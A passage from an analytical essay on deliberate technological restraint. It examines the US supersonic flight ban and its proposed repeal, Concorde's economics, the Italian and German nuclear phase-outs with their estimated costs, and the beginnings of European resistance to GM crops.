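By the end of the tests, about a quarter of residents said they could not live with the booms, though Borsky stressed that the overwhelming majority could. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one to emphasize depends on how much weight one gives to a large minority who never agreed to the noise and would benefit little from the flights.

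The complaints are harder to interpret. Slate reports 655 in the first week. Over the six months, fewer than 5% of residents contacted the FAA, but 70% did not know where to complain, and only 4% thought they had a very good chance of changing anything. Jalopnik reports 9,594 complaints of damage to buildings and payments of $12,845.32 to 229 people, or about $56 each. Engineers found no significant damage to the houses they had fitted with instruments, yet over 40% of residents, and 86% of those who complained, believed that the booms had damaged their homes.

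Residents' attitudes made a large difference to whether they accepted the booms. Some thought the SST essential to the country, the local booms necessary, and the damage imaginary. At the end of the tests, 92% of this group could accept eight booms a day, compared with 57% of those who believed the opposite on all three points. Better publicity probably would not have solved the problem, because even the friendliest group had become less accepting since the first interview. Acceptance of 57% was also low for a transport network that would have to cross towns with no aircraft factory, where support for the SST might be weaker.

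The tests probably understated how much supersonic airliners would have disturbed people. They included no booms at night, and the average overpressure never reached that of Concorde. Annoyance increased from each round of interviews to the next, which Borsky attributes mainly to the stronger booms, though longer exposure may have contributed.

People near air force bases had been complaining about sonic booms since the 1950s, as Gizmodo notes, and the government flew tests over St. Louis in 1961 and 1962, before those over Oklahoma City. The Oklahoma City tests supplied the best numbers, which opponents of the SST used for years. In a radio programme about the tests, Hopkin gives the city's residents much of the credit for the absence of supersonic airliners overhead today. This slightly overstates their role, given the earlier complaints and tests elsewhere.

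### Congress ends the American programme

In *The Great Boomdoggle*, the historian David Suisman divides the opposition into three phases. Until 1966 it centered on one man, the Swedish aeronautical engineer Bo Lundberg. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, then led it through the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. In 1970 the Coalition Against the SST, whose members included the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth, took the campaign to Congress.

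By then the programme was also late and over budget. Boeing had won the design competition at the end of 1966 with an aircraft whose wings swung backwards in flight, but the design proved too heavy, and in 1968 the company started again with fixed wings. Economists as far apart in their views as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson opposed the subsidy, and some scientists warned that the exhaust of a large fleet might damage the ozone layer.

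President Richard Nixon, Boeing and the aerospace unions fought for continued federal funding of Boeing's supersonic airliner. The government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it by March 1971, when the Senate rejected further funding by 51 votes to 46. Boeing then abandoned the aircraft.

Suisman argues that the sonic boom was the key to this victory. The boom certainly drew members to the campaign, but by the time of the vote the FAA had already proposed to ban civil supersonic flight over land, and supporters of the SST were defending an aircraft that would slow down before it reached the coast. The boom probably hurt the SST indirectly. An SST that could not fly supersonically between New York and Los Angeles would sell fewer copies, which strengthened the economists' case against the subsidy.

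Congress declined to pay for an SST, though it did not forbid anyone to build one, and no company was willing to continue with its own money. Milton Friedman had argued that if the aircraft was worth building, the market would make it worth Boeing's while. By that reasoning, Boeing's decision to stop suggests that the aircraft wasn't worth building, at least on the terms available in 1971.

### A ban on speed

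In 1973 the FAA finalized its proposed ban, which prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 regardless of noise. The agency said at the time that it did not object to speed itself. But researchers had been unable to identify an acceptable level of boom, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too limited to enforce one. A speed limit was simple, and any pilot could read the Mach number from an instrument.

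The ban also removed the reason to build a quieter aircraft. Even an airliner whose boom nobody could hear would have needed a special authorization, which the FAA grants only for research and testing in a limited area. In the 1973 rule, the agency said that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it kept the special authorizations partly so that someone could demonstrate this.

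In 1978 the FAA extended protection from sonic booms to the coasts, where people were hearing booms from aircraft still out at sea. Its later efforts on noise from supersonic aircraft dealt mostly with noise around airports, and none would have lifted the ban on supersonic flight over land. It proposed noise limits for take-off and landing in 1990 but withdrew them in 1994, saying it needed more research. It proposed limits again in 2020, then turned to negotiating an international standard.

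Other countries, including Canada, West Germany, Sweden, Norway and Switzerland, made similar rules. Malaysia and India objected to Concorde's sonic booms, which made a planned route from London to Singapore difficult to run. Even if the United States had allowed supersonic flights over land, airlines could not have flown them over most of western Europe.

### Concorde's economics

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962. They expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million but spent more than £1 billion, though inflation accounts for some of the difference. Airlines took out options on more than 70 aircraft. The manufacturers built 20, including prototypes, and only 14 carried paying passengers, seven for British Airways and seven for Air France, which both belonged to the governments that had paid for the aircraft.

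Concorde had about 100 seats and burned roughly a tonne of fuel per seat on an Atlantic crossing, several times as much as a Boeing 747. It could not cross the Pacific without stopping. The first services, in January 1976, ran from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro via Dakar. Flights to Washington began a few months later, and flights to New York in late 1977, after the airlines defeated a local ban in court. Most of the other routes lost money and closed, and by the late 1990s New York was the only regular year-round destination.

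By the end of Concorde's service, a return ticket between London and New York cost roughly $12,000. Most flights were half-empty, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde. It's (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). British Airways still made an operating profit from the early 1980s by charging more and selling the flight as a luxury. But it never had to repay the cost of development, and no airline ever bought a Concorde at a realistic price. British Airways and Air France retired their Concordes in 2003, after a crash near Paris in 2000 and the slump in air travel that followed the attacks of September 2001.

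### How much the ban cost

On one reading of this history, the ban blocked almost nothing of value, because Concorde could not earn back its cost even over the Atlantic, where supersonic flight was allowed and the route had rich passengers, large cities at both ends and hardly anyone underneath. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, about two months before the FAA issued its rule. Fuel prices rose steeply later that year. The 747, which entered service in 1970, was also making long flights cheap, and most travellers preferred a low fare to saving a few hours.

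The other reading is that the ban took away Concorde's largest market and with it any chance to improve the aircraft. Pan Am and TWA had known since 1970 that the FAA intended to close the overland routes. Concorde's makers had designed a version with more range and quieter engines, but could not justify building it for two airlines. Rick Korzekwa's argument about reactors, that a technology stays expensive when firms build few copies, applies more strongly to Concorde, since only 14 went into service. Subsonic jets improved a great deal over the same fifty years, so the fair comparison might be between a modern subsonic jet and the supersonic jet that would have followed several generations of Concordes.

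Concorde's failure over the Atlantic is strong evidence that the supersonic aircraft of the 1970s were not commercially viable, but weaker evidence about later ones. The argument that allowing supersonic flight over land would have led to better aircraft is very hard to test. It assumes that airlines would have bought enough mediocre aircraft to pay for the good ones, even as fuel prices rose, and most of the airlines that held options on Concorde had decided not to buy it.

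There is no good estimate of the value lost to the ban. The FAA's analysis of its plan to lift the ban estimates the paperwork savings, about $2.4 million for industry and the agency together, but not the value of the flights.

A rough calculation with invented numbers does at least show what the answer depends on. Take a cruise of 2,400 miles over land, a little less than the distance from New York to Los Angeles, and ignore wind, climb and descent. An ordinary jet at Mach 0.85 covers it in 4.3 hours. At Mach 1.7, the cruising speed that the American company Boom Supersonic plans for its airliner, it would take 2.1 hours. Suppose that 5 million passengers a year would make such trips and that each values an hour at $100:

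5 million × (2.2 hours × $100 − extra cost per passenger) = value forgone per year

If each supersonic seat cost $100 more than a seat on an ordinary jet, the country would be losing $600 million a year. If it cost at least $220 more, the country would lose nothing, because the extra fare would cancel out the value of the time saved. Even at no extra cost, passengers would have to take more than 70 million supersonic trips a year for the loss to match the $16 billion that Jeffrey Heninger estimated for nuclear power in place of coal. Travellers who value their time at several hundred dollars an hour would raise the loss, but there are fewer of them.

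### The order of June 2025 and the Mach cutoff

On 10 February 2025, Boom flew its small test aircraft, the XB-1, faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. The flight used "Mach cutoff", an effect physicists had understood for decades.

Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air. As a shock wave descends from the cold air around a high-flying aircraft into warmer air, its lower part speeds up and the wave bends upwards, much as light bends when it passes from one material into another. If the air below is warm enough, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. In still air this happens whenever the aircraft flies more slowly than the speed of sound at ground level:

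highest boomless Mach number = speed of sound at the ground ÷ speed of sound at the aircraft's height

On a standard day the limit is about Mach 1.15 (760 ÷ 660), and wind and temperature move it up or down. National Geographic reports a range of Mach 1.1 to 1.3 for Boom's technique and six supersonic flights by the XB-1 without an audible boom. A pilot relying on the effect needs good forecasts of wind and temperature along the whole route, and must allow for high ground, where the air is cooler and the wave has less distance to turn.

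The technique removes much of the advantage of supersonic flight. At Mach 1.2 the 2,400-mile cruise takes about 3 hours, so the passenger saves roughly an hour and a quarter instead of more than two hours. At an extra cost of $100 per seat, the annual gain calculated above would fall from $600 million to about $125 million.

NASA is trying to soften the boom at its source. Its X-59, which first flew supersonically in June 2026, has a very long nose and other features that keep the shock waves from merging. NASA hopes people will hear a thump like a car door closing across the street. This approach would allow higher speeds over land because it does not depend on bending the wave away from the ground. Bernd Liebhardt of the German Aerospace Center told National Geographic that such shaping may not be enough to quiet "superbooms", the concentrated booms made when an aircraft accelerates or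 turns.

On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14304, which directed the FAA to repeal the ban. The deadline was 3 December 2025, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The FAA published its proposal seven months after the deadline, on 2 July 2026.

The proposal would let an operator fly faster than Mach 1 over land if the overpressure at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. The operator would first have to convince the FAA, by measurement or modelling, that it could stay within the limit, and would then need no permission for individual flights. The limit also covers secondary booms, which travel upwards or bounce off the ground and come down far from the flight path.

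The figure of 0.11 psf is between a tenth and a fifteenth of the average boom over Oklahoma City. The FAA based it on NASA's measurements of Mach cutoff flights and a 1980 study of Concorde's booms in New England, not on asking people what they could tolerate. It picked the level at which only a faint rumble and unheard secondary booms remained. The agency concedes that it still lacks the data to answer the question of 1964, which was what level of boom the public would tolerate, so it proposes to allow only flights whose boom does not reach the ground.

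This favours Boom's approach over NASA's. The X-59's thump would exceed the limit, and the FAA wants more research before it permits such aircraft.

### Objections, and what has followed

Sonic boom specialists disagree about whether pressure is the right measure. William Crossley of Purdue University told Aerospace America that a pressure level alone is not enough to judge how annoying a flight will be, and suggested a limit in decibels adjusted to human hearing. Victor Sparrow, an acoustics professor at Pennsylvania State University, thinks a limit of 0.11 psf will probably protect the public until better data are available, and especially approves of covering secondary booms.

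Crossley is right in principle, since a sharp rise in pressure sounds louder than a gradual one of the same size. The difference may matter little at a level this low, but it would matter much more if the FAA later raised the limit to allow aircraft like the X-59.

Noise was only part of the environmental case against the SST. Supersonic aircraft also use more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, which National Geographic calls a major tradeoff, and the proposed limit does not address fuel use. The FAA has not consulted residents as it did in the 1960s. In August 2025, before writing the rule, it held eight listening sessions, all with manufacturers and trade associations. The public could send written comments until 17 August 2026.

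The ban was still in force in early December 2026. The FAA had not issued a final rule, and BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) reports that the agency aims to do so by the middle of 2027. The FAA also had not published the second proposal that the executive order requires, which would set permanent limits on sonic booms and on noise at take-off and landing. Manufacturers need the take-off and landing limits before they can certify an airliner, so the first rule alone would not be enough to start supersonic passenger service. An international standard for quieter booms is not due until 2031.

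Congress may act first by passing the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, which would require the FAA to lift the ban within a year. The House of Representatives passed its version by voice vote on 24 March 2026, and a Senate committee approved another on 22 July, but neither had become law.

### Boom's airliner

If the ban has been the main obstacle to supersonic aircraft, its approaching end should attract investment. Boom has 130 orders and preliminary orders from United, American and Japan Airlines for its 60-to-80-seat airliner, Overture, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026). But Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and GE, Safran and Pratt & Whitney declined to take part, so Boom is developing its own engine.

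In November 2026 Boom ran the core of that engine for the first time. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) explains that the same core will also drive gas turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres. Boom plans to sell the turbines first, to earn money and to prove that the machinery is reliable.

*United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October that Overture would not arrive in 2029 as planned. By then, Boom had moved its own target for the first commercial flight to 2030.

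The engine makers turned Boom down while the ban was in place, so their refusal does not prove that they would stay out of an open market. But a company that can sell every turbine it makes to data centres has a reason to give the airliner lower priority, whatever the FAA decides. Concorde is still the best evidence on whether the ban blocked something valuable, and it suggests that the ban did not. The claim that it did will look much stronger if Overture flies and airlines make money with it over land.

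### The five questions for supersonic flight

The ban is a much clearer case of deliberate restraint than the American nuclear stall. Officials measured the nuisance, the public argued about it for a decade, and the FAA then prohibited the flights to protect people on the ground from the noise. But although Congress heard a great deal about the cost of building the SST, nobody seems to have worked out what passengers would lose if every future supersonic aircraft had to slow down over land. Slow rulemaking also helps explain the ban's long survival, since the FAA wrote it as a limit on speed and then took 53 years to propose a limit on the boom.

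The economic value lost was probably small. A flight from New York to Los Angeles takes about two hours longer on an ordinary jet than it would at Mach 1.7, but it costs less. The loss would be large only if supersonic aircraft would have gone through a long series of improvements, and nobody can say with confidence how good they would have become.

Boeing, its unions and the president fought hard for a subsidy to build the SST, and they came within a few votes of winning it. Boeing evidently did not expect to gain from building the aircraft with its own money, so the defeat is weak evidence of how a powerful industry behaves when it stands to make an enormous private profit.

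Supporters of the SST had warned that the United States would lose its lead in aviation to Europe and the Soviet Union, which did go ahead with supersonic airliners. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months, and Britain and France wrote off most of what they had spent, while Boeing sold 747s to airlines all over the world. The United States came out ahead. This supports the narrow claim that a country can safely refuse a technology its rivals want, but it isn't evidence about refusing one that works as well as its promoters hope.

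The rule has outlasted the aircraft it was aimed at by more than twenty years, but it is now under pressure for two reasons. Investors, Congress and a president who wants the United States to lead the world in supersonic flight have increased the political value of lifting it, and the Mach cutoff has weakened the original objection. So far the FAA has only proposed a change, which would relax the rule only where that objection has weakened. Under the proposal, an airliner that made a boom like Concorde's would still have to slow down before it reached the American coast.

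## Countries that closed their nuclear plants after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Italy and Germany went further than the United States by closing working reactors after long public arguments about safety. Among the usual examples, these phase-outs (planned closures of a country's whole nuclear fleet) are the clearest candidates for deliberate restraint. Keeping a finished reactor is also more tempting than building a planned one, because the owner has already paid for construction.

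Both countries acted after nuclear accidents abroad. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation there, according to AI Impacts, although the evacuation killed many more people.

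### Two Italian referendums

Italy had four power reactors when it held a referendum in November 1987. Voters answered three technical questions, including whether the state could overrule a town that refused a nuclear site, but none asked directly whether to close the reactors. The anti-nuclear side won 70% to 80% of the vote on each question. Politicians treated the result as a verdict on nuclear power, and Italy had shut all four reactors by 1990.

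In 2008 Italians elected a government under Silvio Berlusconi that wanted to build new reactors. It called abandoning nuclear power a terrible mistake that had cost the country over €50 billion. AI Impacts converts this into €1.8 billion a year, but spread over the 21 years from the 1987 referendum to 2008, it comes to about €2.4 billion a year. Neither figure is very reliable, because the total came from politicians who were promoting new reactors, and much of the supposed loss must concern plants that Italy never built, whose costs nobody can observe.

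A second referendum took place in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, and 94% voted against the government's plan. That figure overstates how united Italians were, because the referendum was valid only if more than half of the electorate took part, which gave supporters of nuclear power a reason to stay at home. Turnout was about 55%, so roughly half of all eligible voters actively rejected the reactors. The same ballot also asked about water services and a law that shielded ministers from trial, and some people probably came mainly to vote against Berlusconi. Half the electorate is still a lot of opposition, and these voters had already heard the government's claim about the €50 billion.

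After closing its own reactors, Italy became one of Europe's largest consumers of nuclear power from neighbouring countries, as Zampano (2026) notes in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*. It bought some of this electricity from France.

### Germany's phase-out

The German anti-nuclear movement began in the 1970s with local opposition to a proposed plant at Wyhl, a village near the French border. Protesters occupied the site, and the plant was never built. The movement later produced several national organisations, including the Green Party. Meanwhile, rising regulatory costs made reactors harder to build, though less so than in the United States. New construction stalled in Germany as it did there, and no reactors were started after 1982, long before Germany chose to close any plants.

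In 1998 Germany's Greens entered government with Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats. The coalition banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of the existing ones with their owners. The agreement, which Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026) dates to 11 June 2001, would have closed the last reactor around 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition kept the phase-out in principle but pushed the last closure back into the 2030s.

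The extension lasted a few months. After Fukushima, an estimated 250,000 people demonstrated across Germany. Merkel suspended the extension almost at once and took eight older reactors offline for testing. She also appointed an ethics commission, which recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. By the end of May 2011 the government had decided to return to the 2022 deadline. The eight reactors never restarted, and the other nine were to close in stages.

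Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the end slightly. The last three reactors, due to close in December 2022, ran until April 2023.

### What the closures cost

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) is the main study of the cost. It estimates what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open, which a simple comparison of years cannot show. Between 2010 and 2017, nuclear output halved, while the average wholesale price of German electricity fell from $70.70 to $41.80 per megawatt-hour and net exports grew almost tenfold. But renewable capacity more than doubled in the same years and coal became cheaper, so prices might have fallen further with the reactors running.

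Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine-learning algorithm on records of German power plants from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, wind and solar supply, and the limits of the transmission grid. They then used it to predict every plant's output twice, once with the closures and once with the closed reactors still running. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

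If Germans use 60 gigawatts of electricity in a given hour, and renewables supply 20 and reactors 18, other plants and imports must provide the remaining 22. If closures cut the nuclear supply to 10, those other sources must provide 30. The algorithm estimates which plants would supply the extra eight gigawatts, and the damage depends on each plant's fuel costs, emissions and surroundings. A coal plant upwind of a large city does more harm than the same plant in an empty region.

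Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Deschenes (2022) reports in *Out of phase* that this held through 2019, even when the model allowed for faster investment in renewables. In absolute terms, German coal generation hardly changed between 2010 and 2017, because the new wind and solar plants that could have displaced coal mostly made up for the missing reactors.

The published estimate of the social cost is €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from the deaths caused by local air pollution. That is roughly €36 to €96 a year for each resident. An earlier version of the study, a working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) that covered closures up to 2017, had put the cost higher, at about $12 billion. Its breakdown shows where the money goes:

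| Yearly effect in the 2020 working paper | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Higher operating costs | | $1.6 billion |
| Extra carbon dioxide | 36 million tonnes | $1.8 billion |
| Deaths from air pollution | 1,100 | $8.7 billion |
| Avoided accident risk and waste | | $0.2 billion saved |

The table combines figures from AI Impacts, Merrifield's (2020) testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, and World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. The figures imply a price of $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide and almost $8 million per death. Without a price on deaths, the toll is 1,100 deaths plus $3.4 billion of other costs. AI Impacts' summary of the German case uses this version's numbers, which Jarvis and colleagues later lowered.

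Even the low end of the published cost range is more than ten times the benefit estimated in the working paper. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

As a rough calculation, suppose a severe accident in Germany would cost €500 billion and closing ten reactors costs €3 billion a year. The closures would pay for themselves only if those ten reactors would otherwise have had such an accident at least once every 170 years or so. At that rate, the world's roughly 400 reactors would have one about every four years, whereas Chernobyl and Fukushima were 25 years apart. A society may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they buy insurance, but that reasoning would have to justify a very large premium.

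### Criticisms and other estimates

*German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn*, a paper from around 2020, makes the most direct objection to the charge that closing reactors raised emissions, which it says "does not seem valid". It accepts that emissions from coal plants stayed high for some time, but argues that the phase-out greatly accelerated German investment in wind and solar power, which made these technologies cheaper worldwide.

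Jarvis and colleagues did allow for faster growth of renewables within Germany, so the objection must rest on the worldwide fall in prices, which could be a large effect. But Germany could have subsidised solar panels while keeping its reactors, and the panels would then have displaced coal. Its support for renewables began well before 2011. The objection therefore applies only to the additional investment that politicians would not have supported without the closures.

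The same paper says that a phase-out depends on people's attitudes to risk, and that no medical system or insurance was prepared for accidents like Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is a better defence of closing the plants. A cost-benefit study counts a thousand scattered deaths from soot as worse than a small chance of an accident that empties a region, but the people exposed to both risks may honestly disagree. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) similarly notes that people react more strongly to plane and train crashes than to road accidents, which kill far more people.

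The European Union caps the total emissions of power stations and makes their owners trade permits, so extra coal burning in Germany may have forced some cuts elsewhere. Those cuts could make the climate cost smaller than the table shows, but they would not reduce air pollution for people living near German coal plants.

Other studies also found that the closures increased emissions, but their estimates of the increase differ. *Nuclear phase-out* (2025) summarises simulations by Knopf and colleagues in which keeping German reactors until 2038 would have avoided 45 to 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Knopf and colleagues modelled the cheapest way to meet demand over time, whereas Jarvis and colleagues used records of how plants actually ran. In *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) used hourly generation data to study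 the closure of all 17 reactors and found an increase in avoidable emissions.

The pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet estimates much larger totals. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) attributes 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 24,000 premature deaths to the phase-out by March 2026. That averages 63 million tonnes and 1,600 deaths a year over 15 years, compared with 36 million tonnes and 1,100 deaths a year in the working paper. Part of the difference arises because WePlanet's period includes the years after Germany had closed all its reactors, while the working paper stops in 2017, when ten had closed.

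### Whether the decision-makers knew

German ministers reversed their nuclear policy in less than three months in 2011, which left them little time to work out the cost of the phase-out. The forecasts of its effects that Jarvis and colleagues cite date from 2012 and 2014, and their own first estimate appeared eight years after the decision.

The government that closed the reactors had fought to extend their lives a few months earlier, so it evidently thought them valuable. It must have expected higher costs and more use of fossil fuels for a time. But it probably had no estimate of deaths from air pollution, which turned out to be the largest harm.

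The public seems to have known even less. In a 2015 survey, 81% of German residents supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests this support may partly reflect a lack of information, because it is hard to trace a particular death to a particular coal plant, while many Germans remembered the fear after Chernobyl. He also mentions the strength of the anti-nuclear movement, which dates back to the 1970s. Only the first explanation, a lack of information, implies that better figures would have changed many minds.

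Germany's final closures are better evidence that the country knew what it was giving up. When the government closed the last three reactors in April 2023, the published study had been available for a year, gas had been extremely expensive, and the country had debated whether to keep them running. Keeping them would have saved less by then, since only three were left and their owners had spent years preparing to shut them.

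Italians were not asked in the 1987 referendum whether to close the country's nuclear plants, and they could not have known what closing them would cost. By the 2011 referendum, voters had heard an estimate of the cost, which was if anything too high.

### France, South Korea and China

France responded to the 1973 oil crisis with a rapid programme of reactor building, which its government announced without a debate in parliament. France also had large protests, but they were much less successful than those in Germany.

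South Korea had been working towards a nuclear share of 60%, but stalled at about 30% after Fukushima and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts. Deschenes reports that a later government planned a phase-out, then put it on hold because of worries about energy security. China kept building reactors and had more than ten under construction in 2023, though nuclear power supplied only a small share of its electricity.

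There is little sign that refusing nuclear power put Germany at a serious disadvantage to France. Twelve years after closing its first eight reactors, Germany was still the largest economy in the European Union and richer per person than France. Italy's economy has grown very slowly since the 1990s, and expensive electricity may have contributed, but so did many other things. China's rapid growth did not depend on nuclear power, which supplied little of its electricity.

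The German economy suffered after 2022. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) says that Germany's bet on Russian gas as a backup for wind and solar power "had panned out disastrously", with factories closing as energy prices rose. More reactors would have reduced the gas burned in power stations and probably lowered electricity prices. They could not easily have replaced the gas used in home boilers and chemical plants, so the phase-out explains only part of the damage.

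Keeping reactors did not fully protect a country from electricity shortages either. In 2022, corrosion and delayed maintenance shut about half of the French fleet, and France became a net importer of electricity for the first time in decades. Coal and gas plants in neighbouring countries helped to meet French demand. Countries that share a grid lose less by rejecting a technology, because they can trade with those that use it.

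### The energy crisis and the reversals

The 2022 energy crisis quickly made nuclear electricity much more valuable. Germany postponed its last closures by only about three and a half months. Other countries became less committed to phasing out nuclear power.

Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close its reactors and forbid new ones. Its parliament repealed the law in May 2025 by a large majority. Two reactors still closed later that year because their owner had planned for it and the repeal did not require them to stay open.

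On 23 September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law on a return to nuclear power. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) stresses that the law does not authorise a reactor or choose a site. The law gives the government 12 months to write detailed rules on construction, operation, waste and dismantling, and any reactors are years away. Ministers justify the return by citing climate targets, the danger of relying on imported fuel, and rising demand, including from data centres. They also hope that small modular reactors, partly prefabricated in factories, will be safer and quicker to build.

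Swiss voters approved an energy strategy in 2017 that banned new nuclear plants but allowed existing ones to keep running, according to Oslobođenje's *Švicarska sve bliža izgradnji novih nuklearnih postrojenja* (2026). News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026) reports that parliament voted to lift the ban on 18 June 2026. An alliance of left-wing and centrist parties then collected more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). The referendum will be an unusually clear test of whether opinion has changed, because the same electorate will answer almost the same question about a decade later.

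Spain still had a 2019 plan to close its reactors, which supply about a fifth of its electricity, when conservative parties that support nuclear power won the general election in late November 2026. According to Heatmap News, energy was not the deciding issue. When its reporter asked a representative of a Spanish clean-energy association in 2024 what might change the plan, she replied that Spain was following Germany, Europe's leading economy. One country's phase-out can thus make another's more likely, but this influence can fade when the first country runs into trouble.

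Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, about three quarters of voters supported restarting it, but they made up less than the quarter of the electorate that the law requires. Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima but never settled on a permanent exit. Its utilities had restarted 14 by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Tepco, the company that ran the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor for the first time since the disaster. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, cited by Jarvis and colleagues, found that the higher electricity prices that followed the shutdown led Japanese households to use less energy, which caused more deaths in very cold weather.

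Germany is again debating nuclear power, though its reactors remain closed. The far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed a restart in March 2026, and Taiwan's Central News Agency reported firm resistance from the generation that had campaigned against nuclear power. In June a group of former plant managers told the government that a restart was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The former operators Eon and RWE have less reason to want one. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) reports that the two companies no longer have any use for their stake in the nuclear fuel company Urenco, and that the federal government now wants to invest in Urenco, apparently partly for military purposes.

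### The five questions for the phase-outs

Governments and voters openly decided to end nuclear power because of its dangers. Jarvis and colleagues point out that no change in the economics of German reactors caused the 2011 closures. Friction had already stopped new construction in Germany, but it did not close working plants. The decision-makers knew they were giving up something valuable, though in 2011 they had no good estimate of how much.

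Germany's loss from closing its nuclear plants, €3 billion to €8 billion a year, is better established than any figure for American reactors or supersonic flight, and is modest for a rich country of more than 80 million people. Coal plants and imports replaced the nuclear power, and most of the loss was from deaths that nobody could identify individually.

Consumers bore most of the cost of Germany's nuclear closures. The reactors' owners fought the closures, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation. But the closures also raised electricity prices, which increased profits at most of the country's other power plants. The big utilities owned many of those plants, so the higher profits offset part of their losses on the reactors.

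France and China went ahead with nuclear power. For the countries that closed their plants, the main consequences were dirtier air and higher electricity bills. They remained among the richest countries and could buy electricity from a neighbour's reactors when they needed it.

Not all of these decisions have lasted. Italy's refusal held for 39 years, despite one attempt to reverse it, until parliament opened the way for nuclear power to return at a time of higher demand and less secure fuel supplies. Belgium abandoned its phase-out under similar pressure. Germany kept to its decision through the worst energy crisis in decades, and the closure becomes harder to undo with each reactor that its owners dismantle, even if most Germans come to regret it.

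## Genetically modified crops in Europe since 1996

Most farmers in the European Union (EU) never had the chance to plant genetically modified (GM) crops, whereas Italy and Germany closed nuclear reactors that were already running. No referendum or cabinet decision settled the matter for the whole EU, which has never banned GM crops as such. It has approved dozens of them for import, and European farmers feed them to pigs and chickens every day.

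Farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. EU farmers planted 70,317 hectares in 2024, about 0.03% of the world total, according to the *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026) from Anses, the French food safety agency. All of it was MON810, an insect-resistant maize, grown in Spain and Portugal.

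### What the techniques do to a plant

Breeders have always changed the genes of crops by crossing plants, and since the mid-twentieth century they have also used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, a method called mutagenesis. Genetic modification in the usual sense, or transgenesis, adds a gene from another organism. The American company Monsanto made MON810 by giving maize a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The plant produces a protein that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through the stem. Many other GM crops tolerate a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill the weeds without killing the crop.

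Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a guide molecule to find a particular stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut it. The cell repairs the cut, often with a small error that switches a gene off. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, has compared it to a surgical scalpel (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2024).

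A gene-edited plant can contain no foreign DNA and may be identical to a plant that mutated by chance. This later caused a legal problem because EU law regulated the process of genetic modification rather than the resulting trait.

### The first imports and the supermarkets' retreat

The first large shipments of Monsanto's glyphosate-tolerant soybeans reached Europe in late 1996. In March of that year, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government had announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the announcement made people trust official assurances about food much less. American exporters also mixed GM soybeans with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not avoid them.

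From February 1996 the British supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway sold tomato paste made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary paste and at first sold well. Opinion turned as Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the soybeans. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, later judged the experiments flawed, but by then newspapers were running their own campaigns. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and the big British chains followed in 1999.

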